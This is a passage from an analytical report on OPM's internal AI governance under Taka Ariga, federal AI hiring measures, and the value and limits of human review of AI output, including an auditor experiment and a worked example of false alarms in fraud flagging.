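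Ariga may also have shaped other parts of the operating style. OPM set a minimum number of meetings for the board and no schedule for the Advisory Group, so meeting every two weeks may have been his idea. The shutdown was not in the published plan. The internal chatbots also have a precedent at GAO, where the Innovation Lab had to create secure environments for testing AI, according to EIN Presswire.

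Ariga is the only source for the fortnightly schedule, the group's use of its power to block projects, the scan and its count of 55, the shutdown, the first internal chatbots and GAO's capacity study. The two podcasts do not corroborate each other, because he is the source in both. His account is plausible, and OPM's later policy is compatible with it. Ashmore reported that by September 2025 the agency had provided AI assistants to all knowledge workers and issued interim guidance against uploading sensitive data to public models. The guidance may mean that employees could reach some public models again, but it would also make sense as a rule for personal devices.

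### After January 2025

The administration changed about four months after Ariga arrived. No minutes, agendas or recorded decisions of the board or the Advisory Group appear to be public for the rest of his time at OPM or since, so it is unclear whether the fortnightly meetings continued or whether the board ever overruled the Advisory Group.

The three-member subgroup that recommended risk categories almost certainly could not continue as designed, because one member came from OPM's diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility office and President Trump ordered agencies to close such offices in January 2025. *Agency Comments on the OIG Report* (Kupor, 2025) later listed leading the elimination of these programs among OPM's achievements. Whether anyone filled that seat is unknown.

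Some review work continued. Bloomberg journalist Gregory Korte reported in *US government employs AI to analyze worker personnel files* that in April 2025 OPM published a privacy impact memo on using AI to clean up its personnel records. His report is evidence that OPM documented the privacy risks of at least one AI project, but it doesn't show whether the board approved the project or whether Ariga was involved.

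The nearest thing to an independent check is the OPM inspector general's report, *U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Top Management Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The inspector general had not done any audits specifically on AI, but found that OPM did not appear to have taken all the actions M-25-21 required, such as setting minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, creating a generative AI policy, and updating internal cybersecurity and privacy policies. About two months earlier, Ashmore had reported that OPM had already updated its cybersecurity and privacy policies. The two may have disagreed about what counted as a sufficient update, or the inspector general may not have seen the new versions.

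OPM OIG also thought that staff cuts might have contributed to weaker security and privacy controls. An AI review group like Ariga's depends on security and privacy specialists having time to attend. Kupor accepted that OPM would end the year with about a third fewer employees, but denied that the inspector general's examples showed any loss of capacity. He did not answer the criticism about AI safeguards. He announced a new Privacy & Risk Management Office and a reinvigorated Risk Management Council, but did not say whether either would review AI projects. If the council does, AI could again be discussed as part of a general risk meeting.

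## The federal AI workforce and the limits of human review

Like other agencies, OPM needed people who could build and check its own AI systems. As the government's personnel agency, it also had to write the hiring rules and guidance that other agencies used to find such people. Ariga's role was closer to OPM's own staffing, since a separate associate director handled hiring policy for the whole government. When he arrived, he told GovCIO Media & Research that his responsibilities included attracting talent to OPM and making sure the next generation of data leaders had meaningful career paths. He also mentioned OPM's work for other agencies, such as clarifying hiring flexibilities, but much of that was already finished.

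### Hiring tools for the whole government

| Measure | What it offered agencies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI competencies | A list of the skills AI work requires | July 2023 |
| Direct hire authority | Quicker hiring for certain technical and analyst jobs | December 2023 |
| Pay and leave guidance | A guide to incentives they could already use | Fiscal year 2024 |
| Skills-based hiring guidance and competency model | Help with judging applicants by skills | 29 April 2024 |
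| AI Fundamentals training | 14 introductory sessions | Total as of November 2024 |

All of these except some of the training probably predate Ariga, who started in September 2024.

Direct hire lets an agency advertise a job and appoint a qualified candidate without rating and ranking applicants or applying veterans' preference. OPM authorized it for IT specialists, computer scientists and computer engineers working on AI, and management and program analysts. The authorization covered grades GS-9 to GS-15, the upper part of the government's main pay scale. In 2023 OPM also added data science and operations research, at GS-11 to GS-15, to an older authority for scientific and technical jobs.

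OPM developed the competency model from a survey. Government Executive (2024) reported in February that OPM was about to send the survey to federal employees doing AI work, chief information officers, chief data officers and other experts. Respondents rated the skills and tasks involved in AI work, and OPM says the resulting model validated its 2023 list. Managers can use the model to decide what to test applicants on, which helps people who learned the work without a conventional degree.

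In a November 2024 fact sheet, OPM (2024) credited the administration's "AI Talent Surge" with bringing more than 250 AI practitioners into government in a year. That is a small number for a workforce of 2.2 million, and OPM did not estimate how many of them agencies would have hired anyway. When the administration changed two months later, many were presumably still on probation, the period when federal employees are easiest to dismiss. The fact sheet was published too early to show how many stayed.

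The training reached nearly 18,000 people, under 1% of the federal workforce, at more than 100 agencies. Attendance figures don't show whether anyone used AI better afterwards.

A shortage of interested applicants seems to have been less of a problem than agencies' lack of readiness. OPM's October 2024 technology job fair had more than 2,000 registered attendees and a waitlist of about 3,400. But in OPM's fiscal 2024 human capital reviews, only six of 24 agencies already included AI in their workforce planning. Ten were working on it, three did not include it, and five had not addressed the question. Agencies named budgets as a leading challenge and worried about competing with private employers. The pay guidance could do little to help because agencies would have to fund the incentives it described.

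### The overdue occupational series

An occupational series is a numbered job category, such as 0810 for civil engineers, that agencies use to classify and recruit for positions. The AI in Government Act of 2020 gave OPM 18 months, until late June 2022, to create a series for AI jobs or update an existing one. OPM also had to estimate, where appropriate, how many AI employees each agency had and forecast how many it would need in two and five years.

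In December 2023 GAO found that OPM had not established or updated a series, and Federal News Network reported that the forecasts were missing too. OPM officials had told GAO that a single series "is not conducive to the agency's needs and missions" because AI affects many kinds of work. This is a reasonable objection to one new category for everyone, and OPM did write a separate AI competency model for civil engineers. But the objection does not fully explain the delay, because the Act also allowed OPM to update an existing series.

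In Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho praised the direct hire authority but called the delays "puzzling" and warned that without a series and a forecast, the talent surge could become a "talent blip".

By May 2024, OPM had produced the estimate and the forecast but no series, so GAO kept its recommendation open. In a later status report, *GAO-IG Act Reporting for Budget Fiscal Year 2026*, which mentions events as late as December 2025, OPM wrote that it had completed the corrective actions and was reporting them to GAO. The report does not identify the series that OPM created or updated. GAO still lists the recommendation as open, but its entry is based on the May 2024 assessment. OPM has probably done more since then, but it is unclear whether that satisfied GAO.

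GAO closed two other recommendations, on using temporary assignments between agencies to spread AI expertise, after OPM published an inventory and advice in February 2024. In a separate review, GAO reported that agencies had acted on 13 AI management and talent requirements from Executive Order 14110, all due by the end of March 2024. OPM seems to have responded faster to the president's short deadlines than to the older one set by Congress.

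### OPM's own staff

When Ariga joined, OPM's offices were still deciding which AI roles to fill in fiscal year 2025. The agency planned to focus on data scientists and machine learning engineers, and also wanted skills in data visualization and AI ethics. An AI Talent Lead in its human resources office would track the positions. OPM offered its employees on-demand courses and a path to AI certification. Its compliance plan included no hiring target, and no count of the people it hired for these roles appears to be public.

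OPM did not fully know what skills its staff had. It reported carrying out six of the eight IT workforce planning activities that GAO had asked for, and in March 2025 it did not expect to finish analysing its IT staff's competencies until early 2026. GAO had also recommended in February 2023 that OPM draw up a plan to close skills gaps across the agency. According to MeriTalk, GAO later found that OPM still had no such plan because officials had prioritised workforce changes that fitted the agency's new strategic plan. In its budget proposal for fiscal year 2027, OPM called for more AI to help offset its staff cuts. Without a skills plan, OPM will find it hard to tell which of the lost work AI can do and who is qualified to check the results.

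The AI strategy that Ashmore prepared in September 2025 kept direct hire, the skills-based guidance and the competency model, and added role-specific training tracks. It also stated that OPM did no in-house AI research and development and relied on vendor tools, although its IT office was still building internal chatbots. For most employees, then, the useful skill is judging what a purchased tool produces.

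### Training for particular jobs

Ariga thinks agencies have plenty of general AI training but very little for particular jobs. He told Pondering AI that anyone can find a video about writing prompts, but an accountant, a lawyer or a policy analyst needs to know how to use a specific tool for a specific task. A procurement official who has learned to use ChatGPT may still not know what terms to put in an AI contract, which records to keep, or how to leave an audit trail. Ariga believes only the agency can write that training, because it depends on the agency's own tools and procedures.

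By this standard, OPM's AI Fundamentals series was a starting point. Ashmore's role-based tracks are closer to what Ariga wanted, but Ariga had left by then, and the strategy does not describe what the tracks teach.

Ariga sees unclear rules as a cause of hidden AI use. In his account, agency leaders think AI can do almost anything, while an employee's immediate boss may cringe when someone uses it. Technology executives are struggling to find new skills under pressure to cut costs. Employees don't know what they are allowed to do and don't want to be told off, so some secretly use AI on their phones. He recommends that each organisation state what AI is and is not for, then train people for those uses. He called his evidence anecdotal. Clear rules would probably help employees who are unsure what is allowed, but they won't stop someone who knows a tool is banned and finds it too useful to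 give up.

Ariga does not expect AI to replace accountants, analysts or lawyers, but he expects those who use it well to have an advantage over those who don't. That advantage doesn't determine how many workers an agency will need. If AI lets four analysts do the work of five, one may lose their job even if all five use it well.

### When a reviewer adds protection

"Human in the loop" means that a person reviews or approves an AI system's output before it takes effect. Ariga objects that agencies add this step by reflex and then assume the problem has gone away. Generative AI can answer the same question differently on Monday and Thursday. He thinks review is meaningless if the reviewer does not understand this, because they have no basis for deciding how far to trust either answer.

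The reviewer also has to be able to recognise an invented answer. Ariga gives the example of lawyers whom judges have sanctioned for citing cases that do not exist. A human was in the loop each time, but the error still got through. Ariga thinks this happened because the citations looked credible and nobody had trained the lawyers to open the link or look up the case, not because the lawyers were incompetent.

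GAO's Innovation Lab tried to make its AI tools easier to check. Developers had the model draw on sources they had selected, such as published audit reports and Congress's website, and show where its answers came from. The model displayed its plan for the user to approve before carrying it out, and displayed an explanation of its reasoning afterwards. It also displayed a reminder to review the result. Approving a plan in advance catches some mistakes early, but the answer can still be wrong even when the plan is sound and the explanation is fluent.

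Ariga would not require human review before an AI system acts if that review would be too slow to help. A cybersecurity system can search millions of log entries and cut off a suspicious connection, but an intruder may have taken the data by the time a person approves the action. The example is a good one partly because staff can review the action afterwards and usually restore a connection blocked by mistake. Ashmore described a more cautious use at OPM, a pilot in which AI helps the security team analyze logs and detect threats.

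Ariga also suspects that people sometimes insert themselves into a process to feel relevant. He would rather they spent the time AI saves on more valuable work. But he wants experienced people to judge comparisons of policy documents, and someone to check AI-written code before an agency uses it. He thinks policymaking should stay slow and deliberative.

For AI agents, which take a series of actions on their own, he questioned whether there would be a loop to put a human in. He was comfortable with one AI system evaluating another's output. Such a check could catch careless errors cheaply, but if both learned from similar data, the second may accept the same falsehoods as the first.

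### The auditor experiment

Ariga's main evidence that some review is unnecessary is an experiment on auditors, from a paper he dated to about March 2025. He described it to the Data Foundation without naming the paper or its authors, so the figures here come from his account.

The researchers asked experienced auditors to identify fraud risks based on a known fraud case, and gave half of them access to generative AI. Those with AI worked 30% faster and listed twice as many risks, and twice as many highly relevant ones, as those without. The researchers then tested interns with about one month's experience, and found that interns with AI could outperform experienced auditors without it. When the AI listed risks on its own, the preliminary result was not materially different from that of experienced auditors using AI.

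If the total number of risks and the number of highly relevant risks both doubled, the proportion of highly relevant risks stayed the same. The auditors got a longer list from AI, and someone still had to decide which risks mattered.

*Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* (Wyle, 2025) probably describes the same study. Wyle runs the audit business at Thomson Reuters, which sells software to auditors, so he has an interest in the result. He also reports that novices with AI beat experienced auditors without it, but adds that experienced auditors with AI still beat novices with AI.

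If both accounts describe the same study, the novices seem to have made the AI's work worse, since AI alone did about as well as experienced auditors using AI, who did better than novices using AI. The novices may have deleted valid risks that they did not recognise, which would support Ariga's point that an unprepared reviewer adds little. Alternatively, the study may have been too small to detect a real benefit from the experienced auditors, which would weaken his case for leaving out an expert.

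Using a known fraud case could also have favoured the AI. If the case was public, the model's training data may have included accounts of what went wrong, and its answers may have come partly from them. It would not have that help in a new audit.

The experiment is also hard to reconcile with Ariga's view of jobs. If AI working alone matches an expert who uses AI, skill with AI brings no advantage on that task. Ariga also said that auditors need to have seen real fraud to judge what might happen next. If firms leave the early work to AI, junior auditors will have fewer chances to develop the judgement that later review depends on.

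### From lists of risks to decisions about people

Mistakes in a list of fraud risks usually do little harm. An irrelevant item wastes some of an auditor's time, and other audit procedures may catch a risk that the list leaves out. Ariga would also have humans adopt the audit plan based on the list, so he is moving human judgement to a later step. But when AI scores a job application or flags a benefits claim, the next step may be a refusal, and a mistake then harms the applicant or claimant.

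Ariga would not let AI decide who has committed fraud. He told the Pondering AI podcast that AI can only identify anomalies, which people then have to validate and investigate. Compliance staff had told him that they would almost rather have no red flags than many false ones.

False alarms are a serious problem because fraud is rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and a tool catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the honest claims. It flags 450 fraudulent claims and 950 honest ones, so about two thirds of the flagged claims are honest. (The 5% fraud rate loosely follows a figure Ariga cited from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, but that figure is for revenue lost to fraud. The share of claims could be much lower, which would make the proportion of false alarms higher.) If the agency stops payments automatically, 950 honest people lose money. If it uses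 reviewers, they have 1,400 files to read and may start skimming. Ariga described a similar temptation when he told the Data Foundation that he gets so many AI-written résumés that he wonders whether to read them at all.

Other audit research gives more reason to doubt that reviewers will be alert. Shipman (2025) described an experiment on how auditors respond to fraud warnings from data tests that someone else built. The researchers were concerned that auditors feel less ownership of an inherited test and so act less sceptically when it raises a red flag. The tests were ordinary data analytics, but an employee using a purchased AI tool is in much the same position. Rozario, an audit researcher, draws the more usual conclusion in an article from the Gies College of Business (2025). The article presents AI as useful when people contribute to it and oversee it, and warns that unchecked AI may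 produce more hallucinations than facts.

M-24-10 is closer to Ariga's position than his criticism of reflexive review might suggest. For rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, it required agencies to train operators to interpret the output and to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Agencies also had to identify the decisions that AI could not make without additional human oversight, and to build in a fail-safe to limit the harm where a person could not intervene in time. Ariga's cybersecurity example could meet these requirements, but a benefits system that refused claims with only another AI checking it almost certainly could not.

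The auditor experiment is a poor reason to relax those rules, because it did not test decisions about individuals or measure what happens when an error affects someone. It does point to a gap in M-24-10, which required training and oversight but set no standard for how many of the AI's errors a reviewer should catch. An agency could measure how many its reviewers do catch by adding files with known errors to their normal work and counting the ones they send back.
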